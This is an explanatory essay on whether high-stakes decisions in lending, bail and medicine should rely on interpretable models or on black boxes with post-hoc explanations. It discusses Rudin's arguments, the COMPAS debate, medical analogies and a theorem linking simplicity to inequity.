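# Interpretable models or explained black boxes in high-stakes decisions

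## What counts as an interpretable model and what counts as a black box

Banks, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who goes home on bail and who receives a treatment. A computer fits the model to records of past cases, and the model then turns the facts of a new case into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default. An interpretable model is constrained in form so that a person can follow how it computes that prediction. A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Researchers disagree about which kind should be used in high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can harm a person's finances, liberty or health. Much of the disagreement concerns the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, the claim that making a model interpretable makes its predictions less accurate.

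### One loan application, scored twice

Suppose a lender records five things about every applicant: yearly income, total debt, length of credit history, late payments in the past two years, and applications for credit in the past six months. An invented applicant earns $42,000, owes $21,000, has had credit for two years, has paid late once and has made two recent applications. The lender scores her with a rule list of four lines:

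1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt is more than 45% of income and the credit history is shorter than three years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has made more than four recent applications, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Line 1 does not apply to her, but line 2 does because her debt is 50% of her income, so the lender turns her down. She can check both facts behind the refusal, and if a clerk typed 2 years of credit history instead of 12, she can prove it. She can also see that paying off $2,100 would bring her debt down to 45% of her income and get her the loan. The loan officer, who knows that she starts a job at $47,000 next month, can redo the calculation with the new salary and approve the loan, since her debt would be 44.7% of her income. An auditor can see every way an applicant can be refused, run old files through the list,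 count the people refused under each line, and check whether those refused under line 2 are mostly young people, who have had little time to build a credit history.

Interpretable rules are not necessarily good ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

Suppose the lender switches to boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Each of, say, 300 trees checks a few facts about the applicant and raises or lowers the score by a small amount. The total converts to a 31% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Nobody can keep 300 trees in mind, so the lender attaches a post-hoc explanation, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces after training. Two widely used methods, LIME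 and SHAP, split a prediction into one contribution per variable. The lender's chart starts at the average applicant's 14%, adds 9 percentage points for debt, 6 for the short history and 3 for the late payment, and subtracts 1 for income.

The applicant can still check her five recorded facts, and she learns that debt counted most. She does not learn how much debt to pay off, because the contributions describe her file as it stands, and a $2,100 repayment might lower the 300 trees' output a lot or not at all. A counterfactual, another kind of post-hoc explanation, gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that several such changes usually exist and that the lender cannot know which is easiest for a given person, who may find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid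 job, or the reverse. The rule list does not identify the easiest change either, but it shows her all the options at once.

If the software allows it, the loan officer can enter the new salary and run the model again to get a new percentage and chart. With access to the model, the auditor can still run thousands of old files through it and compare refusal rates between groups. But she cannot find every combination of inputs that leads to a refusal by reading the model, and she now has to check the explanations as well. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes, and it can match the model's final answer without doing so. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions of a model that does not include race as a variable.

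### Data, accuracy and AUC

The lender's file is tabular data, which is arranged in rows of records and columns that each have their own meaning. Rudin and her co-authors contrast tabular data with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single element, such as a pixel, is not useful on its own.

To build either model, an analyst splits the past loans at random into training data and test data, fits the model to the training data, and measures its errors on the test data. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against changes in who applies. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that both parts come from the same distribution, while the people who apply after the model goes into use may differ from those in the past data, sometimes because of the model itself.

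Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. A useless model can still have high accuracy. If 90 borrowers in 100 repay, a model that predicts everybody will repay is right 90% of the time. Many comparisons therefore use AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, here a defaulter, above a random negative one.

The AUC can be calculated by hand for five borrowers from the test data. The model predicted risks of 31% and 12% for the two who defaulted, and 25%, 10% and 5% for the three who repaid. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter at 31% ranks above all three repayers and the one at 12% ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

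The AUC depends on who is in the sample. If we add three obviously safe repayers, each with a predicted risk of 1%, they bring six new pairs, all in the right order, and the AUC rises to 11/12, about 0.92, although the model has not changed. Rudin and her co-authors describe a published case in fertility medicine where the researchers had included many obvious cases and so reported an inflated AUC. AUC also ignores the size of the predicted risks, so halving all of them would not change it. Studies such as *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, on breast cancer, separately measure calibration, which is whether 31 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 31% actually default.

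### The main families of model

Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models this way and, as Lipton notes, gives interpretability as a reason. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a prediction at the end of every branch. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example that a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

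A model is sparse if it uses few variables, rules or terms. A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole-number points that a person can add by hand. One for sleep apnoea, which Rudin and her co-authors reproduce, gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for an index of at least 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 go for a test. A woman of 64 with hypertension and an index of 33 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she goes for the test. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and would not go.

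A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each variable. The curve for income, for example, can show risk falling steeply until income reaches some level and then flattening out. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a common version. Scoring systems are a special case in which each curve has only a few steps, with whole-number heights.

Boosted trees, like those in the loan example, add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees and have long been the standard black-box method for tabular data. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*), and no human can follow them from input to output.

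### Too complicated, or secret

The neural network is a black box because it is complex, while COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is one because its formula is a trade secret. COMPAS draws on more than 130 inputs. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

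Outsiders can do more with a complicated model than with a secret one. If the owner releases a complicated model, researchers know which variables it uses and can examine its parts separately. If the model is secret, they may not even be able to submit a test case. Publication would end the secrecy of COMPAS, but a neural network is just as hard to follow after its weights are published. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. A rival could work out a short formula from its outputs, so, as Rudin notes, an owner who wants to protect the formula has a reason to make it longer than necessary.

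### Running it, reading it, understanding how it was trained

People may mean different things when they call a model interpretable, and Lipton distinguished three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single answer.

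The loan officer can simulate the four-line list. A logistic regression on 80 variables would involve too much arithmetic for her, but she could still read the weight on late payments. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past borrowers most like the new one and predicts their most common outcome. That procedure is easy to understand, but impractical to carry out by hand over 50,000 files. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sort current methods along these lines in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, with decision trees under simulatability, logistic regression and EBMs under decomposability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency.

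Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest the three properties, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This does not always seem to hold, because a clerk can run the Broward County rule list in seconds without knowing how the search program found it.

Sorting models by family also has a weakness, as Lipton recognized early, because size matters more than type. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. "Size" is itself ambiguous. A balanced tree with 1,024 end points needs only ten questions for any one applicant, so the officer can follow each decision without understanding the tree as a whole.

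### A matter of degree, with no agreed definition

Molnar therefore asks how much of a model a person can interpret: all of it, some parts, or only single predictions. He would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any. Rudin describes a credit model where only single predictions can be interpreted. It lists hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, too many for anyone to read through, but any one ground that applies is a complete and faithful reason for a given refusal. The border between interpretable models and black boxes is also blurred. Molnar notes that if each tree in a set of boosted trees can split the data only once, their sum becomes something like an additive model, which most people count as interpretable.

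A shorter model isn't always clearer, either. Rudin and her co-authors suggest that a loan model might work better as several small models, one for length of credit, one for past defaults and so on, with a final step that combines them.

Researchers disagree about the terms as well as the boundary. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collected definitions from thirteen publications. In one, "interpretability" and "explainability" are synonyms, while Rudin treats them as rival approaches. In another, interpretability depends on the reader, so the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because what helps a reader varies by field. For example, using few variables makes a loan model easier to read, but using few pixels doesn't help with a model that classifies photographs.

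*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a given user if two procedures always give the same answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the inputs into the user's terms and the user works out the answer alone. If the procedures agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. A full check is easy for the loan list because its four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations. A 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, which is too many to check.

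In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, the same group (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that being able to predict a model's output is not enough. An experienced loan officer may learn whom the boosted trees will refuse without knowing why. The group adds three conditions: the model keeps only the information the task requires, its variables mean what the user takes them to mean, and its form is one the user can reason with. This definition is more precise than any before it, but it assumes we already have a description of how the user reasons, which is hard to establish for an actual loan officer.

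### Three positions

Rudin and her co-authors hold that people making high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model wherever possible, rather than a black box with an explanation attached. Defenders of tested black boxes reply that good performance in proper trials is reason enough to rely on a model, whether or not anyone can follow how it works. Those who favour post-hoc explanation would keep the more accurate black box and explain its predictions afterwards, which Lipton notes does not reduce predictive performance.

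## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin first argues that interpretable models don't generally predict much worse than black boxes. If they did, a court or a hospital would have to weigh the extra errors against the models' other advantages. The rest of her argument concerns what goes wrong when people rely on a black box and an explanation of it.

### The argument, premise by premise

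On tabular data with meaningful columns, Rudin writes, boosted trees and neural networks often predict no better than logistic regression or a rule list once an analyst has prepared the data properly. She had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she does not claim that accuracy and interpretability never trade off. She thinks people believe in the trade-off on poor evidence. She criticises a chart by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which models lose accuracy smoothly as they become easier to explain. The chart is not based on any data, and its axes have no units. Published comparisons can also mislead, because reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Tuning a single method can change its accuracy more than switching to another.

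She argues from logic that an explanation must differ somewhere from the black box if the lender still needs the black box. An explanation that matched what the black box computes in every case would be the same model in readable form, and the lender would no longer need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

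Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong", but her argument doesn't prove this, because an explanation can leave things out without stating anything false. "You would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt" describes only a tiny part of a model, but anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the same file with the debt reduced. Rudin herself accepts such partial reasons from the credit model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, where one ground is enough to explain one refusal.

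Partial explanations may still omit what the reader needs. Rudin's example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the maps for "husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A viewer learns which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it. Similarly, the chart for the refused loan applicant attributes 9 percentage points to her debt but doesn't show how the 300 trees combined that debt with her short credit history.

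Judges and doctors also know things that are not in the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, though Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who cannot see how much a defendant's age or record added to the score has no reference point for deciding how much to add for a worse crime or subtract for a drug treatment programme. An interpretable score provides that reference point, but the judge still has to guess how much the new fact should count. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, therefore consider limits on these adjustments, such as letting judges lower a score but never raise it.

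Finally, complicated inputs breed errors. Suppose clerks mistype 1% of the items on the COMPAS survey, each independently of the others. The chance that a form of 130 items has no mistake is 0.99^130, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms contain at least one. (Rudin puts it more cautiously, as more than one survey in two.)

Most of those mistakes cannot change the risk score, however, because most items do not enter it. Rudin and colleagues concede that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the 137 items they count, which lowers the share of affected forms to 23%. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, counts only six inputs in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which would make the share 6%. Both counts may be right, since the published formula adds up a few subscales that each combine several answers. A form that asks only for age, sex and number of prior offences would contain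 a mistake 3% of the time.

Short forms are also vulnerable to data-entry errors, because each entry counts for more. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) describes a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial. Although a public formula does not prevent such mistakes, it lets anyone who knows the true record find them by recalculating the score.

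### Three rules against COMPAS

Most of the evidence about COMPAS comes from one Florida county. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used public-records requests to obtain the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested again. They published the data, and researchers have reused it since.

CORELS, a program that searches for the best short rule list, produced the Broward County list from this kind of data. The list's three rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

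Rudin reports that, on the Broward data, the list and COMPAS correctly flag similar shares of the people who are later arrested and wrongly flag similar shares of those who are not. Courts pay a licence fee for COMPAS, while the list is free.

She and her co-authors do not recommend using the list. They value it because people can quickly see what is wrong with it. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and it predicts arrest for a person with three prior offences at 23 but not at 24.

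In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) fitted a linear model to two variables, age and number of previous convictions. It performed almost identically to COMPAS in both accuracy and bias, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* They also paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend. These participants were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, since nearly half the defendants reoffended and always predicting "no" would be right more than half the time.

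The company, equivant, objected that Dressel and Farid had probably tested the two-variable model on the same data they had fitted it to, which would overstate its accuracy. This is a minor concern for a model with two weights fitted to thousands of records, though a test in another county would be better evidence. The company also took the two models' equal accuracy as proof that COMPAS works. COMPAS may well predict as accurately as the data allow, but that gives a court no reason to choose it over a free formula.

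Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, give a better defence of the long questionnaire in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Probation officers use such tools to decide who needs drug treatment or help finding work, as well as to predict arrests, and they cannot identify those needs from age and past convictions. Holsinger and colleagues also thought the volunteers had an unfair advantage, because they saw only the most relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they were right.

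Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. On the Broward data, the results were nearly the same as before. Accuracy was 64% for volunteers, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression on the few facts the volunteers saw. On three other datasets, the volunteers did worse than the statistical tools, especially when they got no feedback.

Lin and colleagues also found that two or three variables are not always enough. In two of their datasets, they added ten more facts about each person, such as education, employment and drug use, to a logistic regression. This hardly changed its accuracy, because few people had a risk above 50%, so the best guess was nearly always "no". But it did improve how the model ranked people by risk. In one state, the half ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later returned to prison, against 74% for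 the existing risk tool. This is evidence against using very few variables, but not for using black boxes, since the model that improved was a logistic regression.

The Broward data also contains too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica, which meant to study people over two years, correctly left out people it had followed for less time who had not reoffended, but wrongly kept those who had. This added 998 reoffenders to the file and raised its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects the measured accuracy of COMPAS. It could matter more for a rule list, which predicts arrest for a group when most of its members reoffended. Without the extra cases, reoffenders might no longer be a majority in some groups, and the search might return different rules.

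### Secret more than complicated

COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. The owner told Rudin and colleagues that it is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. Comparing it with CORELS therefore doesn't quite show that simple models beat complex ones, although people often cite the comparison as evidence of this.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) tests this more directly by comparing methods on a wide range of recidivism problems. Boosted trees and another black-box method were no more accurate than ridge regression, a form of linear model, at any balance between missed reoffenders and false alarms. But two older methods for building readable trees and rules, CART and C5.0, could not produce models that were both accurate and interpretable, so the paper uses optimised point scores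 instead. An organisation that tries only the older methods could conclude in good faith that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable.

COMPAS does illustrate the drawbacks of secrecy. ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores and reported that black defendants received higher ones even after allowing for age and criminal record. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* questions whether ProPublica had the role of age right. The official guide gives a formula in which every year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If the scores followed that formula, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no record, would lie on a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they lay on a curve that fell steeply for the young and then flattened.

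After subtracting this curve, the researchers predicted the rest of the score with and without race as a variable. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it, so race added little. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal record are known. They could not confirm this because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. The company replied that the formula in its guide was only an informal description. If the real formula had been available, the researchers would not have needed to infer the role of age from a scatter plot.

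The company also says that every agency using COMPAS can see how it works. Defendants do not have that access, and in Wisconsin the presentence report given to the court includes a notice that the method is proprietary.

### The New York power grid

Rudin came to her view through a project with Con Edison, New York City's electricity company. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included repair tickets typed by dispatchers, cable data going back to the 1880s and many tables with no documentation. She first tried a black box. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that it was "a disaster" because she was recommending repairs that made no sense.

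She then switched to simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who could see which variables raised a manhole's predicted risk and say where that contradicted what they knew of the grid. Their comments exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. The team corrected the data, fitted new models and went back to the engineers. Accuracy rose well above that of the early black boxes, and the team's most accurate models were sparse ones built this way.

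The methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Rudin therefore distrusts the usual comparison, in which researchers rank several methods on one dataset. Such a test holds the data constant, whereas in New York the data improved. If an interpretable model helps people repair the data, its main contribution to accuracy comes in the next round of modeling, which the test does not cover.

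The case is good evidence that an interpretable model can help experts find errors, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be interpretable. If the methods differed by only 1% on the same data, a black box retrained on the corrected records would probably have performed about as well. An explained black box might also have revealed some of the errors. Rudin makes a similar concession about a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

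### Her position in 2025 and 2026

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) challenges Leo Breiman's 2001 claim that accuracy generally requires more complex methods. She thinks he compared complex models with the wrong simple ones, namely plain linear models and trees from CART, his own 1984 method, which builds a tree by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best one. Unlike a linear model, which must change the risk by the same amount for every year of age, an additive model can change it by different amounts at different ages, and it still fits on a sheet of paper. Rudin now uses "simple" to mean models of about that size, including optimised trees and point scores.

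She also now stresses noise when describing where her claim applies, whereas in 2018 she stressed tabular data with meaningful columns. In a noisy problem, such as predicting arrests or loan defaults, the outcome is partly random even when every recorded variable is known. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is not noisy in this sense, and she grants that enormous neural networks dominate image and language tasks. She holds that sparse additive models and sparse trees are enough for most noisy tabular problems. In August 2026 she told Scallan that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support more complexity, and that she and her collaborators have since proved results explaining why.

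This makes the claim narrower and easier to test. In some tables, the inputs almost fully determine the outcome, as when sensor readings leave little doubt about whether a part is faulty. Her argument doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do well on such data.

### The reply of Crook and colleagues

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) call Rudin's account of the trade-off "incomplete and misleading", although they do not set out to dispute her conclusion. They define the trade-off as the claim that for some real tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. Rudin denies that this holds in general, so they could both be right. A bank or a court needs to know whether the trade-off holds for its own task.

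Crook and colleagues point to images, language and games such as Go as exceptions to Rudin's claim. Researchers spent decades designing variables by hand for such tasks, and neural networks that learn their own did far better. Crook and colleagues infer that some patterns are too intricate for a simple model to use. Rudin has since conceded that neural networks dominate in images and language. But none of the examples involves tabular data, so the objection limits her claim but does not apply to loan files or arrest records.

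Crook and colleagues also think she is too pessimistic about explanations. They argue that her complaint fits methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but that other methods use its internal workings. They cite a check of whether saliency maps respond to the features that matter for a classification. Some methods passed and another failed, which shows that explanations differ in quality and that researchers can weed out bad ones. But passing one check does not make an explanation faithful in general, and Crook and colleagues admit that saliency maps can omit minor features, including one that would reveal a bias.

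Their next objection is that finding a simple, accurate model may take too long, even if one exists. The search for the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every possible dataset. This has been less of a problem in practice than it sounds. CORELS found its best rule list for Broward County in under a minute, and in 2025 Rudin reported that programs find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

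Analysts' and experts' time is harder to save. Rudin agrees that interpretable models take more of it, and thinks high stakes justify the extra time. Crook and colleagues agree, but want to add time to the trade-off as a third factor. With a fixed amount of time, a developer must choose between performance and explainability, while more time can improve both. They illustrate this with an idealised surface that, like the DARPA chart, is not based on data.

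Their more damaging objection is that Rudin allows the interpretable model many rounds of work with experts without asking how well people could explain a black box given the same time and money. In the power grid case, for example, the engineers commented on interpretable models, but Rudin does not describe anyone giving them a carefully explained black box to criticise. We therefore cannot know from her account how many of the same errors they would have found that way.

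## The case for relying on tested black boxes

Defenders of tested black boxes would judge Rudin's New York models only by how well they identified dangerous manholes. They draw much of their case from medicine.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like these to defend black boxes in medicine. As *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises his argument, medicine and machine learning both produce powerful tools before anyone understands the causes at work, so causal explanations are often misleading and the evidence has to come from testing. London would evaluate a model as regulators evaluate a drug, preferably in a randomised controlled trial. In his view, if patients do better with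 the model, doctors can rely on it without understanding how it works, as they do with lithium.

Trusting an explanation over a test can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

London sets a demanding standard. According to Grote, London asks for evidence about patients' health, because more accurate diagnosis does not always improve health. A hospital that adopts a neural network because of a high AUC on old records has not met that standard.

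The comparison with drugs works best when the alternative is a less accurate model. If a point score is as accurate as the network, the hospital has no reason, on London's argument, to choose the network. Rudin thinks interpretable models usually do match black boxes on tabular data, so much of their disagreement is about how often interpretable models are less accurate.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) extend the argument beyond medicine. People trust paracetamol because of the trials behind it and the agencies that approved it, even though researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and his co-authors conclude that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms.

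They add that understanding does not guarantee trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who learned of this rule would stop trusting the program. But the example also shows why a readable model helps, because a reader would find the rule at once, while an auditor testing a black box would have to think to check the colour of people's cars.

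### What makes a black box reliable

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to say what evidence is enough. Under their "computational reliabilism", doctors are justified in believing a model's results if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can support that claim by comparing the model's output with known answers and experimental data, and by checking that its results are not an artefact of how they built it. Doctors can also consider how well such systems have worked and what experts think of them.

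Durán and Jongsma prefer this evidence to an explanation, because they think the explanation would need to be justified too. If a second program draws a chart of how a skin-cancer classifier works, the doctor needs a reason to believe the chart, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a rule list, which a doctor can follow without a second program. Their main response to Rudin's proposal is to ask whether building interpretable models would "defeat the purpose of having AI altogether", which depends on how accurate such models are.

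Grote thinks they name the right kinds of evidence but set no standard for any of them. Under their formal definition, a reliable model only has to be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. A model that is right 55% of the time would meet this definition if the unreliable one did no better than a coin toss. A hospital needs to know how much accuracy and robustness to require.

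Doctors can accept a reliable prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. Grote argues that opacity makes such decisions harder, since a doctor who does not know what a prediction was based on cannot easily tell when to override it.

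### Whether good results carry over

A model's test results from one hospital may not hold at another. Researchers often expect a drug's average effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice if the trial includes patients from all the relevant groups. Grote argues that they cannot expect this of a model's performance, which may be worse even at another hospital in the same city because the staff there label data differently, treat different patients or use different cameras.

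His example is a neural network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Durán and Jongsma themselves acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

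The Thai case is better evidence for local testing than for interpretable models. A simpler model would have received the same bad photographs, and nobody had to understand the network to notice the problem. London could accept Grote's point and ask for a new evaluation at every hospital, but approving a black box would then be much more expensive than the comparison with drugs suggests.

Interpretability would have helped more with another failure that Grote describes. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on printed text, as the network in Rudin's X-ray example did, or on the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not expose this, but a doctor who could see what the model used would reject the model immediately. Training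 on larger and more varied data also reduces such errors, but Grote notes that privacy rules make large medical datasets hard to collect.

### Other means to the same ends

Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020), which Pedeferri (2021) summarises in a piece of the same name, questions whether there is a black box problem at all. Krishnan first asks whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the computation behind it, or the reasons that justify it. Describing the computation does not justify the prediction. If we ask someone why she gave an answer and she describes her neurons firing, she has told us the cause but not her reason. Similarly, a complete account of a neural network's calculations would not show a refused applicant why the refusal was right.

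A rule list does better here because line 2 of the loan list both produces the refusal and is the reason the lender gives. The applicant may still ask why the debt limit is 45% of income and not 50%, and the list does not contain the answer.

Krishnan's second argument is that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness and reliability, and should consider every way of reaching those goals. This is convincing for some goals, since the auditor in the loan example could compare refusal rates between groups without reading the boosted trees. It is less convincing for correcting a typing error, because the applicant would depend on the lender to rerun the trees. Krishnan acknowledges that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

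### People are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. Nobody can inspect a doctor's reasoning directly, and hospitals accept the account the doctor gives afterwards. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they do not fully understand. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison with American appeals courts, which check whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved the judge.

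In a reply that Grote reports, Günther and Kasirzadeh object that faults in a technical system come from people's design choices, and that correcting them requires examining the technical details. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because an appeals court can examine the judge's stated reasons, while boosted trees give only a score.

The argument also compares a black box with an unaided person, whereas Rudin compares it with an interpretable model. The argument may show that a court should not reject a well-tested model merely for being opaque, but it gives the court no reason to prefer that model to an equally accurate rule list. An auditor can check a rule list more thoroughly than either the black box or the judge.

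### A theorem against simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) go further in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, arguing that simplicity itself does harm. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts them from the top down. They define efficiency as the average true value (such as the chance of repaying a loan) of the accepted applicants, and equity as the share of them who belong to a disadvantaged group.

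They assume that an applicant's true value depends on the recorded facts and not on group membership. They also assume that higher-value combinations of facts have a higher ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants, and that different sets of applicants never have the same average value by coincidence. A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, puts applicants who share certain facts in the same cell and ignores their other facts. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's true average value as a score.

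Suppose 100 people from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D apply for loans, and the lender can record two facts about each applicant.

| Low debt | Clean payment record | Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 40 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 60% | 20 | 25 |
| No | No | 30% | 20 | 35 |

The ratio of A to D falls from 2 in the top row to 1, 0.8 and 0.57, as the theorem requires. (These round numbers contain some coincidental ties, which tiny changes to the repayment rates would remove.)

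The lender has money for 60 loans and uses a simple rule that considers only debt. The 100 low-debt applicants, 40 of them from D, have an average repayment rate of 82%. If the lender picks 60 of them at random, it can expect 49.2 to repay and 24 to come from D.

If the lender instead uses both facts and lends to everyone in the top row, 54 borrowers should repay, but only 20 come from D. The fully accurate ranking is more efficient than the simple rule but less equitable. To improve on the simple rule in both respects, Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the 20 D applicants in the top row out of the low-debt cell and put them first. The lender expects 18 of them to repay. It gives the other 40 loans at random to the remaining 80 low-debt applicants, who repay 80% of the time and a quarter of whom are from D. That adds 32 expected repayments and 10 borrowers from D, for totals of 50 repayments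 and 30 borrowers from D. The new rule also beats the simple one for any smaller number of loans, and the two do equally well from 100 loans upwards.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule in their model can be improved in this way, although this sometimes means moving weaker A applicants down or moving only a random part of a group.

Their second theorem concerns the incentive to use group membership. If a lender knows an applicant's debt and credit record, group membership adds no information, because applicants with the same debt and record repay at the same rate in both groups. But it helps predict repayment when the lender knows only debt. Two-thirds of low-debt A applicants have clean records, compared with half of low-debt D applicants, so the repayment rates are 83% for A and 80% for D. Lending only to the 60 low-debt applicants from A raises the expected number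 of repayers from 49.2 to 50, and nobody from D gets a loan.

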